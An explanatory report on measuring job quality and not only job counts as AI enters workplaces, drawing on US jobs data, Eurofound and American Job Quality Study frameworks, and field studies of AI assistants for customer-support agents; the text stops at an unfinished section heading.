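# Measuring job quality as well as job counts as AI enters workplaces

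## What job counts miss and what job quality means

Job quality means the features of a job that affect the worker's well-being: pay, security, hours, intensity, autonomy, use of skills, safety and voice. Job quantity is the number of jobs and the hours people work in them. Statistical offices in most rich countries publish figures on quantity every month or quarter but survey quality far less often. Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) at work has also been mostly about quantity, above all displacement, meaning the loss of jobs, hours or hiring because technology does the work.

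Generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content on request, drafts letters and answers customers. Other AI software draws up shifts, sets the pace in a warehouse or scores telephone calls. Any of these can change a job considerably without ending it. A worker may keep the same contract, hours and wage but find the work harder or more interesting.

### What the standard figures record

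The United States jobs report for November 2026 is fairly typical of what governments publish. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) builds it from a survey of employers, which covers the number of people on the payroll, their hours and their pay, and a survey of households, which covers who is working and who is looking for work. BLS counts anyone who worked at least one paid hour in the survey week as employed. According to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes the BLS figures, payrolls fell by 6,000 in November and unemployment was 4.0%. The average private-sector week was 34.4 hours, and average hourly pay was $38.10, up 3.0% over twelve months.

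Unemployment fell in the same month as payrolls, which economists found confusing, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026). The two figures come from surveys that ask different people different questions, so they can diverge in this way. BLS also revises its counts, and PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) notes that revisions took 78,000 jobs off the September and October totals.

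Layoff announcements are a looser measure. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, adds up the cuts that US employers announce. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the total at 75,321 for November and 692,510 for the year so far, 41% below the same months of 2025. Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 of the November cuts, against 1,265 in October, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The trade magazine cautions that Challenger counts the reasons employers give, which nobody verifies, and that announced cuts do not always become lost jobs. The AI figure rose sixteenfold in a month, so it probably depends heavily on a few large announcements.

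Hours and pay come closest to describing the job itself, but an average week of 34.4 hours doesn't distinguish calm hours from frantic ones.

### AI and employment totals in 2026

Total employment has changed little so far, and the clearest change is in the hiring of young people. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no economy-wide job loss associated with AI in US payroll records. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of workers of similar age in less exposed occupations. (Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it.) The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mainly from reduced hiring and shrinks when the researchers account for education. They call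 it a descriptive pattern, not an estimate of what AI caused.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, these firms had fallen 11% further behind their own earlier employment path than non-adopters had. The whole gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs, at adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. The study found no wage effect, and the employment effect was too small to show in national employment. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) reports similar results from France, where young people in exposed occupations got fewer permanent contracts but total staff did not clearly differ at firms that use AI intensively. By contrast, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in US graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026.

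The Australian government has gone further than most in turning such evidence into regular monitoring. *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), compares 355 occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. From then to February 2026, employment grew by 5.6% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. The department also used a statistical model to test whether the link between exposure and growth changed after November 2022. The model implies that employment in an occupation one standard deviation above average exposure was about 2% lower than the earlier trend would have produced. The department treats this only as a reason to keep monitoring, because the result loses statistical significance under two alternative measures of exposure, and when analysts exclude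 the COVID-19 period from the baseline.

DEWR also states the limits of its report, which covers employment, hours worked and job advertisements. The department says it did not measure job quality, work intensity, or any effect of AI on pay or productivity. It lists surveillance and changes in the tasks within jobs among its other omissions. The report finds that employment of software and applications programmers, an occupation highly exposed to AI, rose by 25% after November 2022. That figure does not show whether programmers now work faster, supervise more machine-written code, or enjoy their work more than before.

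### Seven dimensions of job quality

Eurofound, the European Union's agency for living and working conditions, has the most developed scheme for measuring what job counts miss. Its *Job quality* defines job quality as how far a job's features help people stay healthy and well and keep working over the years, and describes it as something that can complement measures of job quantity. The agency divides job quality into seven dimensions, two of which have rough counterparts in the US monthly jobs report.

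| Dimension | What it covers | Nearest figure in the US monthly jobs report |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | Pay from the job | Average hourly earnings |
| Prospects | Job security, chances of advancement | None |
| Skills and discretion | Use and growth of skills, training, say over how to do the work | None |
| Working time | Length of hours, unsocial schedules, flexibility | Average weekly hours |
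| Work intensity | Pace, deadlines, simultaneous and emotional demands | None |
| Social environment | Support from colleagues and managers, intimidation, discrimination | None |
| Physical environment | Physical risks and demands | None |

For Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, interviewers spoke face to face with 36,644 workers in 35 countries, for about 45 minutes each. The agency found that every dimension of job quality had improved over the past 15 years except social environment and work intensity. Intensity got worse for women and better for men, so an average over both sexes would hide most of the change. Opposite changes can also cancel out within a single dimension. Under skills and discretion, workers reported better access to training and more use of their skills, but less ability to influence collective work processes or apply their own ideas.

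This is why Eurofound declines to publish one overall score. Eurofound (2021) found that the four indices in an earlier version of the scheme, which now has seven, were only weakly associated with one another and did not move in similar directions. A single score would let a pay rise offset a loss of autonomy, and someone in the statistical office would have to decide how much each counts. The drawback of publishing seven indices is that they are harder to put in a headline than an employment total.

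Algorithmic management is the use of software to instruct, schedule, monitor and evaluate workers, or to help managers do so. It usually depends on digital monitoring, which is the use of digital tools to collect data on workers' time, location, activity or communications. Both can affect several dimensions of job quality, namely autonomy (a worker's control over the order, method, pace and timing of the work), work intensity and the social environment. Only a minority of European workers report algorithmic management, though the share varies greatly between occupations.

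Deskilling, another common worry, has two meanings that writers often confuse. It can mean that the job requires less skill. If software drafts every reply to a customer, an employer can hire people who know less about the product. It can also mean that the worker retains less skill. An experienced employee who accepts the drafts for two years may no longer be able to write a good reply alone. Job descriptions and hiring standards reveal the first kind of deskilling, but detecting the second requires testing workers without the tool.

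The evidence on how AI affects these dimensions is mixed. *The Impact of AI on Labour Markets* (2026), a research review by the European Training Foundation, an EU agency, concludes that AI's effect on total employment is close to zero, but that its effects on working conditions are significant and often opposed. The benefits it lists are more interesting tasks, better physical safety, more responsibility and higher job satisfaction. The harms are a faster pace, less autonomy, closer monitoring and underused skills. Highly skilled workers tend to get more of the benefits and low-skilled workers more of the harms. Workers do best where AI supports them and worst where managers use it to control them.

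### Demands, control and strain

The standard explanation of why a fast pace exhausts one worker and suits another is the demand-control model, which the American researcher Robert Karasek proposed in 1979. Karasek rated jobs on two scales, psychological demands and control. Psychological demands are how much work there is, how fast it comes and how much of it conflicts. Control, which he called decision latitude, combines the freedom to decide how to do the work with the chance to use and develop skills. High demands with low control make a high-strain job, in which Karasek expected exhaustion and depression. High demands with high control make an active job, which can be tiring but helps people learn. Low demands with high control make a relaxed job, and low demands with low control make a passive one, in which skills and initiative may decline.

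A measure of work intensity therefore means little without a measure of control. Later research broadened control to include resources of every kind. In this broader sense, job strain occurs when a job's demands exceed the resources it gives the worker to meet them. A table from a webinar on the quality of work by Canada's Future Skills Centre (FSC, 2022) pairs demands with resources: work intensity with task discretion and autonomy, unsocial schedules with flexible hours, and job insecurity with training and career opportunities. An AI tool can affect either demands or resources. For example, a system that summarises a customer's history before a call adds a resource, while one that shortens the pause between calls adds a demand. An employer may well introduce both at about the same time.

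### Why not simply ask whether workers are satisfied?

Job satisfaction is easy to ask about, and it belongs in any full account because how people feel about their work matters in itself. But it is an unreliable measure of the job itself, because people adapt to their conditions and start with different expectations. Someone who has spent three years under close monitoring may come to see it as normal and give the same score as before, although the monitoring has not eased. A worker whose last job was worse may be content with conditions that a newcomer finds hard to bear.

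Unhappy workers also leave, and a survey of current staff misses them. In an invented team of ten, five people rate the job 8 out of 10 and five rate it 4, so the average is 6. If three of the dissatisfied workers resign and nobody has replaced them yet, the average rises to almost 6.9, even though the job hasn't changed. The premise is realistic, since Eurofound finds in its European survey that employees with better scores on some of the job quality indices are less likely to intend to quit.

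Eurofound's four-index study therefore uses self-reported features of jobs that are associated with well-being and leaves out preferences and attitudes. A question about how often a person works to tight deadlines would fit this approach, for example, but one about whether the person likes the job would not. People may still misremember or compare themselves with colleagues when they answer, so "objective" here describes what the interviewer asks about and does not guarantee that the reply is accurate. Where employers keep records of schedules, call lengths or injuries, these can serve as a check.

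### An invented example

In a made-up example with simple numbers, a customer-support agent spends a 420-minute day on 30 easy contacts of 8 minutes each (240 minutes) and 9 hard ones of 20 minutes each (180 minutes). The employer then installs a chatbot that handles all the easy contacts. Customers with hard problems had been waiting in a long queue, so the agent spends the freed time helping them.

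| | Before the chatbot | After the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Easy contacts per day | 30 | 0 |
| Hard contacts per day | 9 | 21 |
| Share of time on hard contacts | 43% | 100% |
| Average length of a contact | 10.8 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Headcount, hours and pay | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The agent no longer gets an easy call between two difficult ones, but none of the figures in a standard jobs report change. The European Training Foundation describes the same mechanism in real workplaces, saying that AI adoption often makes work more intense because machines do the simple tasks and people are left with those that take more thought and emotional effort.

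The table does not contain enough information to tell whether the new job is worse. If the agent can take as long as a problem needs, authorise a refund and have a few minutes to recover after an abusive call, this could be an active job in Karasek's sense, and some people would prefer it to repeating the same password instructions thirty times a day. If the employer instead keeps the old target of 39 contacts, the agent would have under 11 minutes for problems that take 20, and would look slow in every performance report. New recruits would also have no easy contacts to learn on.

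### The case for counting jobs first

Governments had good reasons to begin with counts. Losing a job is usually a larger harm than seeing it get worse, because the worker loses the wage and any security, colleagues or use of skills that came with it. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that displaced workers also face unemployment and mismatched skills, which make the move to a new job slow and costly, and that most economic models skip over this period. Counts are also timely. BLS published its November figures on 4 December, whereas Eurofound's overview of interviews from 2024 is dated 2026. Counts are easier to compare across places too, since "unemployed" means much the same thing in Ohio and in Queensland, while a "good social environment" may not. If pay already reflects working conditions, as many economists hold, jobs and wages together cover most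 of what matters.

The pace of AI progress strengthens the argument. Much of the employment evidence concerns tools that firms adopted in 2023 or soon after. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have improved quickly since then and could replace a larger part of a job. DEWR quotes two very different forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to affect only 5% of jobs heavily within ten years, while Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that it could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The department's own quarterly estimates, though erratic, show a clearer negative link between AI exposure and employment in recent quarters than just after 2022. If Amodei is even half right, job losses will be the main labour-market problem of the decade, and a statistical office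 with a limited budget should give priority to detecting them.

All of this supports keeping job counts and improving them, but they can't replace measures of quality because they show only how many people have work, not what the work is like. Suppose the invented call centre had no queue of waiting customers. Its hundred agents would face 900 hard contacts a day, which 43 agents could handle. If the centre kept only those 43, an employment count would record the loss of 57 jobs, which is the graver harm. It would record the other 43 jobs as preserved, although each now consists entirely of hard contacts.

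The evidence from 2026 resembles those 43 jobs more than the 57. In the American, Danish and French studies, employers mostly hired fewer people and kept the staff they had, so most workers in exposed occupations still have their jobs, and a headcount records only that they are employed. Quality figures also need to be read alongside job counts, since average quality can rise merely because bad jobs have disappeared. Even if unemployment reached 20%, the top of Amodei's range, four in five people in the labour force would still be working. Many of them would work alongside the systems that had replaced their colleagues, and would have fewer other employers to go to if conditions got worse.

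## The American Job Quality Study and how a good job is counted

The American Job Quality Study, which began in 2025, is the closest American counterpart to Eurofound's survey. The polling company Gallup runs it with Jobs for the Future, a nonprofit that works on training and employment, and the Families & Workers Fund, which pools money from foundations. Susan Houseman, an economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, led the team that designed the questions. According to the Upjohn Institute's *About the AJQS*, the project grew out of an earlier effort in which more than 70 experts recommended better ways to measure job quality.

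Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2025) reports the first round of the survey, in which 18,429 people aged 18 to 75 filled in a questionnaire online or on paper between 13 January and 25 February 2025. Gallup recruited them at random and weighted their answers to match the working population. The national figures have a margin of error of plus or minus one percentage point. Anyone who had worked for pay, even if only for an hour, in the previous seven days could take part, so the sample includes freelancers and people who work informally for cash.

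The researchers survey the same people each year, add new participants, and plan a third round for 2027. They also make the data public, as the Upjohn Institute announced in *Beyond the paycheck* (2026). Public access is useful because the sponsors want to improve jobs as well as measure them, and anyone who distrusts their definition of a good job can use the data to test another.

### The rule for a quality job

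The study divides job quality into five dimensions, which overlap heavily with Eurofound's seven. Each has a minimum threshold.

| Dimension | What a job needs to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| Financial well-being | Pay of at least $5,287.50 a month, some paid time off, job security |
| Workplace culture and safety | Physical safety, respect, support and a sense of belonging, with no discrimination, harassment or bullying |
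| Growth and development | A chance of promotion, training or mentoring in the past year, new things to learn |
| Agency and voice | About as much influence over pay, working conditions and new technology as the worker thinks right |
| Work structure and autonomy | Two weeks' notice of hours, steady hours, freedom over method, varied tasks, enough time, no constant rush |

The pay figure is three times the federal poverty level for a family of two, and half of all employees earn that much or less. The figure is the same in every state, although rents differ greatly. Part-time workers can meet the threshold with lower pay if, for example, they are not in financial distress and do not want more hours.

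Gallup scores each dimension 1 (high), 2 (medium) or 3 (low) and takes a plain average. A job with an average below 1.67 is a quality job, unless it scores 3 on financial well-being. Gallup does not classify workers who gave too few answers (177 in 2025).

Elsewhere in the same report, Gallup instead defines a quality job as one that meets the thresholds on at least three dimensions. The two definitions can classify the same job differently. A job with five scores passes the averaging rule if they total 8 (an average of 1.6) or less, and fails if they total 9 (an average of 1.8) or more. If meeting a threshold means scoring 1, a job that scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3 meets three thresholds but fails on its average, while one that scores 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 passes on its average but meets only two thresholds. The published percentages probably rest on the averaging rule, because the report's appendix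 sets out that rule in detail, with its cut-offs.

### Who has a quality job

In 2025, 40% of US workers had a quality job. The share was higher among freelancers, the self-employed and informal workers (46%) than among employees (39%), despite their less regular income and benefits. Among employees, 45% of men and 34% of women had quality jobs. The gap by education was wider, from 54% of people with a graduate degree to 28% of those with no education beyond high school. Asian and white employees were more likely to have quality jobs than Black, Hispanic and multiracial employees, and only 29% of those aged 18 to 24 had them. By industry, the share ranged from 53% in professional services to 26% in retail and in warehousing.

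In the second round, Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) puts the share of workers with quality jobs at 41%. *A majority of Americans have low-quality jobs* (Peck, 2026) describes this as unchanged from 2025, and the one-point difference from the first report is within the margin of error. More than 11,000 people answered in both years, so the researchers could also see who had changed employers. Jobs for the Future's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) reports that 15% of employees who lacked a quality job in 2025 were with a different employer a year later, compared with 8% of those who had one.

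A steady total can hide problems in a single dimension of job quality, such as scheduling, which software increasingly handles. Gallup's *Work Schedules Fail Millions of U.S. Employees* defines a high-quality schedule by three conditions. Employees must know their hours at least two weeks ahead or largely set their own, their weekly hours must vary by no more than 25% over a month unless they choose otherwise, and they must have a say in at least two aspects of the schedule, such as which days they work. By this standard, 62% of employees lack a high-quality schedule.

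The 62% figure combines the 27% of employees whose schedules Gallup rates as low quality with the 35% whose schedules it rates as medium. The summary in the 2025 report describes all 62% as having "unstable, unpredictable" schedules, but its own data contradict this. Only 27% have unpredictable schedules and 28% have unstable ones, so at most 55% have either problem. The most common problem is lack of control, which affects 41%. Part-timers are more likely than full-timers to have a low-quality schedule (34% against 25%) but also more likely to have a high-quality one (39% against 35%).

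### Technology and workers' say over it

The survey measures how much influence workers say they have over new technology in their jobs, such as software, AI tools and robots, and how much they think they should have. Gallup calls the difference a voice gap. In Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied*, 12% of employees report a lot of influence and 25% some, while 71% think they and their colleagues should have at least some. 55% have less influence than they think they should. The gap is more common for pay (69%) and less common for working conditions (48%).

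A voice gap depends on how much say people expect as well as how much they have. Employees with no more than a high school education report smaller gaps over pay and working conditions than college graduates do, although they are far less likely to have quality jobs. Some of them may expect less. An employer could therefore improve its score on this dimension by persuading staff not to expect a say over technology. Eurofound avoids this problem by leaving out preferences, but its method therefore can't show whether workers get the say they want.

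About 42% of employees said their employer or clients use cameras, handheld devices or software to monitor their performance, while 40% said they do not and 17% were unsure. Of those who are monitored a lot, 61% want more influence over technology than they have, compared with 45% of those who are not monitored. In interviews, workers' views of monitoring depended heavily on how the data was used. An insurance administrator whose supervisor can see her unfinished emails and offers help as deadlines approach called it "a really good system of support". A telecoms technician whose company tracks his keystrokes and how hard he brakes described it as micromanagement.

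The Upjohn Institute's *The American Job Quality Study (AJQS) 2025 Questionnaire and Constructed Variables* (2026) includes the question about monitoring, but Gallup does not use the answer to score any of the five dimensions of job quality. An employer could start logging every keystroke without changing a worker's score, unless the worker also felt less respected, more rushed or less able to influence decisions. Researchers who want to study monitoring have to use the underlying data.

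### A threshold, separate indices or a sum of money

Gallup's method is a threshold count, which classifies jobs as good or bad by how many minimum standards they meet. It produces a single figure that is easy to report. It also limits how far high pay can make up for everything else, since a salary of $20,000 a month scores no better than one of $5,300. However, it misses changes that don't cross a threshold. Even a simple average involves a choice of weights, since it treats a safe workplace and a chance of promotion as equally important.

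Eurofound's separate indices leave readers to decide for themselves whether a job with higher pay and a faster pace is better overall.

With the money equivalent, researchers settle that question by estimating how much pay workers would give up for a better working condition, then deducting that amount from the wage of anyone who lacks it. Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais made such estimates in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017), using an experiment with people applying for jobs at a US call centre. Applicants chose between a standard schedule and an alternative, at wages the researchers varied at random. On average, they would have given up 20% of their wages to avoid a schedule the employer set at short notice, and 8% for the option of working from home. Most would have paid nothing for flexible hours, though a minority valued them highly.

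For *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States and Implications for the Structure of Wages* (2023), Nicole Maestas and co-authors asked a national panel to choose between pairs of hypothetical jobs that differed in pay and in features such as pace, physical effort, paid leave and autonomy. They then checked the results against jobs people had actually taken. They estimated that workers would give up roughly 9% of pay to set their own schedule and roughly 4% for a relaxed pace instead of a fast one.

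A hypothetical job shows how the three methods can disagree. A dispatcher earns $5,400 a month for regular daytime hours at a comfortable pace. She is treated well, gets training and has slightly less say than she would like, so her scores are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 1. Her employer then brings in software that assigns shifts a few days ahead, including evenings and weekends, and sets a fast pace. The employer also raises her pay by 10%, to $5,940. Her score for work structure and autonomy worsens from 1 to 3, and the other four stay the same.

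To get the money equivalent, the example adds the average prices above, 20% for the schedule and 4% for the pace.

| Method | Before the software | After the software | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Average 1.2, a quality job | Average 1.6, a quality job | No change |
| Separate indices | Starting point | Earnings better, working time and work intensity worse | Mixed |
| Money equivalent | $5,400 | $4,514 | Worse by $886 a month |

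The national share of quality jobs would not change even if this happened to a million dispatchers. The money equivalent reflects the loss, but it is less precise than it looks because the prices are averages. A dispatcher who would give up only 5% of her pay to avoid irregular shifts would value the new job at $5,405 and be very slightly better off. Prices also depend on what people can afford. A worker who struggles to pay the rent may refuse to give up any pay for a calmer job, even if the pace exhausts her.

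A national statistical office should publish separate indices first, then add a threshold count as a headline figure. The money equivalent is more useful for judging a particular trade-off, such as a pay rise in return for worse shifts.

### Do wages already compensate for bad conditions?

These methods would be less necessary if wages rose whenever conditions got worse. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that unpleasant work has to pay more or nobody would do it. Sherwin Rosen gave the idea its modern form, and his *The Theory of Equalizing Differences* (1986) is the standard statement. In a competitive market, workers compare conditions as well as pay, so an employer with worse conditions than its rivals has to pay more to attract equally able people.

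At the average prices, the dispatcher's employer would have to pay her about $7,105 a month, $1,705 more than before, to make the new job as attractive as the old one. The company would change the job only if flexible shifts and a faster pace were worth more to it than that premium, and both sides could then gain. The premium might be much smaller, because the people who mind such shifts least would be the first to apply. On this view, a law that forbids short-notice scheduling takes away an option some workers would choose.

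There is evidence for part of this. Many studies find higher pay in jobs with a greater risk of death, a danger that is fairly visible and well recorded. The two experiments also show that workers would give up some pay for better conditions. But that willingness only measures how much workers value a condition. It doesn't show whether employers compensate workers who lack it.

Maestas and her co-authors found that accounting for working conditions often makes inequality look larger, because well-paid workers tend to have better conditions too. Gallup's 2025 survey shows a similar pattern. Warehouse employees were less likely than those in any other industry to say they live comfortably (10%, against 27% of all employees) or to strongly agree that they are treated with respect. Only 55% of them said they were free to decide how to do their work, compared with 71% of employees overall.

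The lowest-paid jobs are often worse in other ways too, so pay is a poor stand-in for job quality across the whole workforce. This is consistent with Rosen's theory, which compares workers of similar ability. Highly skilled people can command more total compensation and may take part of it as pleasant working conditions.

Even among similar workers, higher pay may not make up for worse conditions. One cause is employers' market power. If a town has only one large warehouse, its staff have nowhere comparable to go when the pace rises, so the company need not pay them more. Difficult job searches can have a similar effect where there are many employers. Finding a better job takes time and involves risk, and people with bills to pay may accept the first tolerable offer. In *The Pervasive Absence of Compensating Differentials* (2009), Stéphane Bonhomme and Grégory Jolivet found that European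 workers highly valued conditions such as job security, yet wages barely reflected them. They attributed this largely to the difficulty of moving between jobs. The American turnover figures suggest a similar difficulty. Workers without quality jobs left their employers nearly twice as often as those with them, but 85% had not changed employer after a year.

Workers also cannot demand extra pay for conditions they don't know about when they accept a job. The 17% of employees who are unsure whether their employer monitors them can hardly have negotiated extra pay for it. Software makes this worse because it lets an employer tighten a target or shorten the notice for shifts long after the worker has signed the contract. Wages should in theory adjust as people leave, but that may take years, and until then workers face worse conditions without extra pay.

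### What a yearly national survey cannot do

In Gallup's 2026 results, 52% of employees who use AI at least weekly have quality jobs, compared with 32% of those who never use it. Jones (2026) notes in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users are more likely to hold quality jobs already, and graduates are more likely both to use AI and to have good jobs. The gap is therefore not evidence that AI improves jobs. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* that 28% of employees use AI at least weekly, while 54% have not used it at work.

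Following the same people over time lets researchers compare a worker's job before and after a change. But someone who starts using AI may have been promoted or changed employer in the same year, and companies that adopt AI early may differ from others in how they treat staff. To isolate the effect of a tool, researchers need similar workers who did not get it, or got it later, ideally at the same employer. A national sample rarely contains such pairs. The questionnaire also sorts workers into only 23 broad occupations, so a customer-support agent whose calls a chatbot now answers may be in the same group as a payroll clerk.

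Another difficulty is that the results exclude people without paid work. If employers cut one job in forty, and none of those was a quality job, the share of workers in quality jobs would rise from 40% to 41% without any job getting better. That one-point rise would be as large as the difference between the published totals for 2025 and 2026. This is called a composition effect, a change in average job quality caused by a change in the mix of jobs.

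The survey is also slow. Gallup collected the 2026 answers between 26 January and 24 March and published the main results in October. AI use can change noticeably in that time. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that, in a separate Gallup survey, the share of employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 46% to 50% in one quarter.

Faster measures exist, but they cover less. The University at Buffalo's *The U.S. Private Sector Job Quality Index (JQI)* (2026) comes out monthly because it uses official payroll data, but it compares jobs only by weekly pay. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* proposes asking monthly questions about AI in the government's household survey, which would track adoption more closely. As things stand, workers whose employer introduced pace-setting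 software in April 2026 could not report the change until the 2027 round. If that round keeps to the same timetable, the results will appear about eighteen months after the software was introduced.

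## An AI assistant for customer-support agents

In 2020 and 2021, a large American software company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant, some of them months before others. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) used the delay to compare agents who had the assistant with those who did not yet have it, a kind of comparison that national surveys rarely allow. Their paper, *Generative AI at Work*, appeared in final form in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. It is best known for finding that the assistant made agents about 15% more productive, but it also contains evidence on how the job changed.

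### The job and the tool

The company sells software to small businesses. Its support agents, most of whom work in the Philippines, answer technical questions by text chat. A chat takes about 40 minutes, and agents spend much of that time working out what is wrong. Some customers swear or type in capitals. Industry estimates suggest that 60% of agents in support centres leave each year.

An outside supplier built the assistant on a GPT model from OpenAI and trained it further on past support chats, labelled with how long each took and whether the agent solved the problem. The supplier also marked top performers' chats so that the model would learn from them, and trained the model to favour empathetic replies. During a chat, the assistant shows the agent suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents can send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. On average, they followed 38% of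 suggestions.

### How the rollout identifies an effect

Only two people ran the training sessions, and the budget limited the number of licences, so colleagues in the same team got the assistant at different times. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received the assistant.

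The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, an agent resolves 2.0 problems an hour before getting the tool and 2.5 afterwards. Over the same months, colleagues without it go from 2.0 to 2.2, perhaps because a busy tax season has ended. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, or 0.3 problems an hour. The researchers also adjusted for time in the job, because new agents improve quickly anyway.

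The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Managers chose who went first, so the estimate would be wrong if they picked people who were about to improve. As a check, the researchers instead used the date when anyone on an agent's team first got access, which depends less on the individual agent. The effects were at least as large. They also found similar gains among 22 agents the company had picked at random for a small pilot.

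With the assistant, agents resolved 0.30 more problems an hour, a 15% gain on the earlier average of 1.97. This is at the low end of the 15–30% that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report for field experiments with generative AI. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing and resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

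### What changed for the agents

Customers became friendlier in their messages. The researchers used software to score tone from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the score rose by 0.18 from an average of 0.14, a large change. Requests for a manager fell by about a quarter, from roughly 6% of chats. Among agents with less than six months' experience, the share who left was about 10 percentage points lower than the usual 25%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are more cautious about this result, because the company may have given licences to people it expected to stay.

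Agents also handled more chats, going from 2.4 an hour to almost 2.8, while the average chat shortened from 43 minutes to about 39. These averages imply that an agent had about 1.7 chats open at any moment before the assistant and 1.8 afterwards, so agents were probably handling slightly more at once. Because they also dealt with more customers, requests for a manager over eight hours of chatting would fall from about 1.15 to 1.0, a drop of 13%, which is only about half the drop per chat.

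In the demand-control model's terms, the assistant raised both the demands of the job and the resources for meeting them. Newer agents apparently thought the added resources were worth the added demands, if the figures on departures are right.

### Learning that lasted through outages

The assistant occasionally broke down for minutes or hours, which gave the researchers a natural test of how well agents worked without it. Others have since set similar tests for doctors and programmers. Agents who had used the assistant for only a month were not much faster during an outage than before they got it. Those who had used it for three months were faster even without its suggestions, so its benefit did not come only from typing for them.

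This is evidence against deskilling in the sense of workers losing ability, at least over a few months. But the improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Outages were rare, and the researchers could measure only how long chats took during them, not whether the agent solved the problem. The most experienced agents may face a different risk. They followed more suggestions over time, although the quality of their work fell slightly. The researchers suspect they put less effort into finding their own answers.

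### What the study did not measure

The researchers did not survey the agents, so they have no direct measure of stress. Customers' tone and staff departures are indirect signs. An agent can have polite customers and still go home exhausted, or stay in a bad job because they can't find another.

The assistant's effect on agents' autonomy is also unclear. Agents were formally free to ignore it, but the study did not track whether managers pressed them to use it. Less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones, which may mean that they learned better ways to help people or that they had less room for their own style.

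The researchers had no pay records either. Performance bonuses made up an estimated 20–40% of a typical worker's take-home pay, and managers believed that some agents earned more with the tool. The managers also said that companies commonly raise targets when too many people meet them. For example, an agent who needs to resolve 2.2 problems an hour to earn a bonus would get it if the assistant raised her rate from 2.0 to 2.3. If the company then raised the target to 2.5, she would return to her old pay while resolving more problems an hour. The company could also keep the target and employ fewer people, since the researchers calculate that it could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours.

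The study also does not settle who owns the expertise in the assistant. Top agents wrote many of the chats it learned from, yet they gained nothing in productivity, and their experience became less scarce once newcomers could catch up in two months. The company could reply that it had already paid for those chats and that good staff have always taught new ones, but it can keep using the model after those agents leave, and in every office. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether firms should pay workers for this data. An extra payment seems fair when an employer uses someone's work to train a tool that makes that person easier to replace.

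The tool is also old. The company started using it about two years before ChatGPT's release, and current models can run many support conversations without a human. Two 2024 experiments at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, show some of what has changed, although AI has improved a great deal since then.

### Alibaba's assistant

The first experiment tested a similar assistant on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job. Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 of them, chosen at random, for four weeks in January and February 2024. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Taobao's support chats average under eight minutes, much shorter than those at the software company, and agents usually handle two or three at once.

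Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify a problem by 7.9% but the length of the whole chat by only 1.1%. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The number of customers who came back within three days with the same problem did not change. The researchers point out that Alibaba's rules on what agents may offer stayed the same. An agent who could not authorise a refund before still could not do so, even with a faster diagnosis.

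The average effect was small, but the assistant had large and opposite effects on different groups of agents. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the 20% of agents whom customers had rated lowest and fell by 0.28 points for the 20% rated highest. When the top agents used the assistant, they seem to have spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly. The researchers think the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked well.

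Alibaba also asked agents what they thought, which the American study could not do. In an anonymous survey five months later, 834 people replied.

| Share who agreed that the assistant... | Highest-ranked agents (93) | Two lowest ranks (191) |
|---|---|---|
| Is helpful to their work | 62% | 71% |
| Makes their work easier | 67% | 66% |
| Makes them more motivated | 61% | 71% |

About one in nine agents in each group disagreed that the assistant made their work easier. Two-thirds of all respondents said they tended to follow its suggestions when they were busy. Many agents therefore seem to use it as a resource when demands are highest.

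These answers are encouraging, but they don't show that the assistant caused an improvement. Every survey statement about the assistant was favourable to it, and none covered stress or pressure to work faster. Everyone had the assistant by then, so there was no comparison group. Nearly a fifth of respondents reported having worked for more than two years, so the survey probably included people outside the experiment.

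### When the AI runs the conversation

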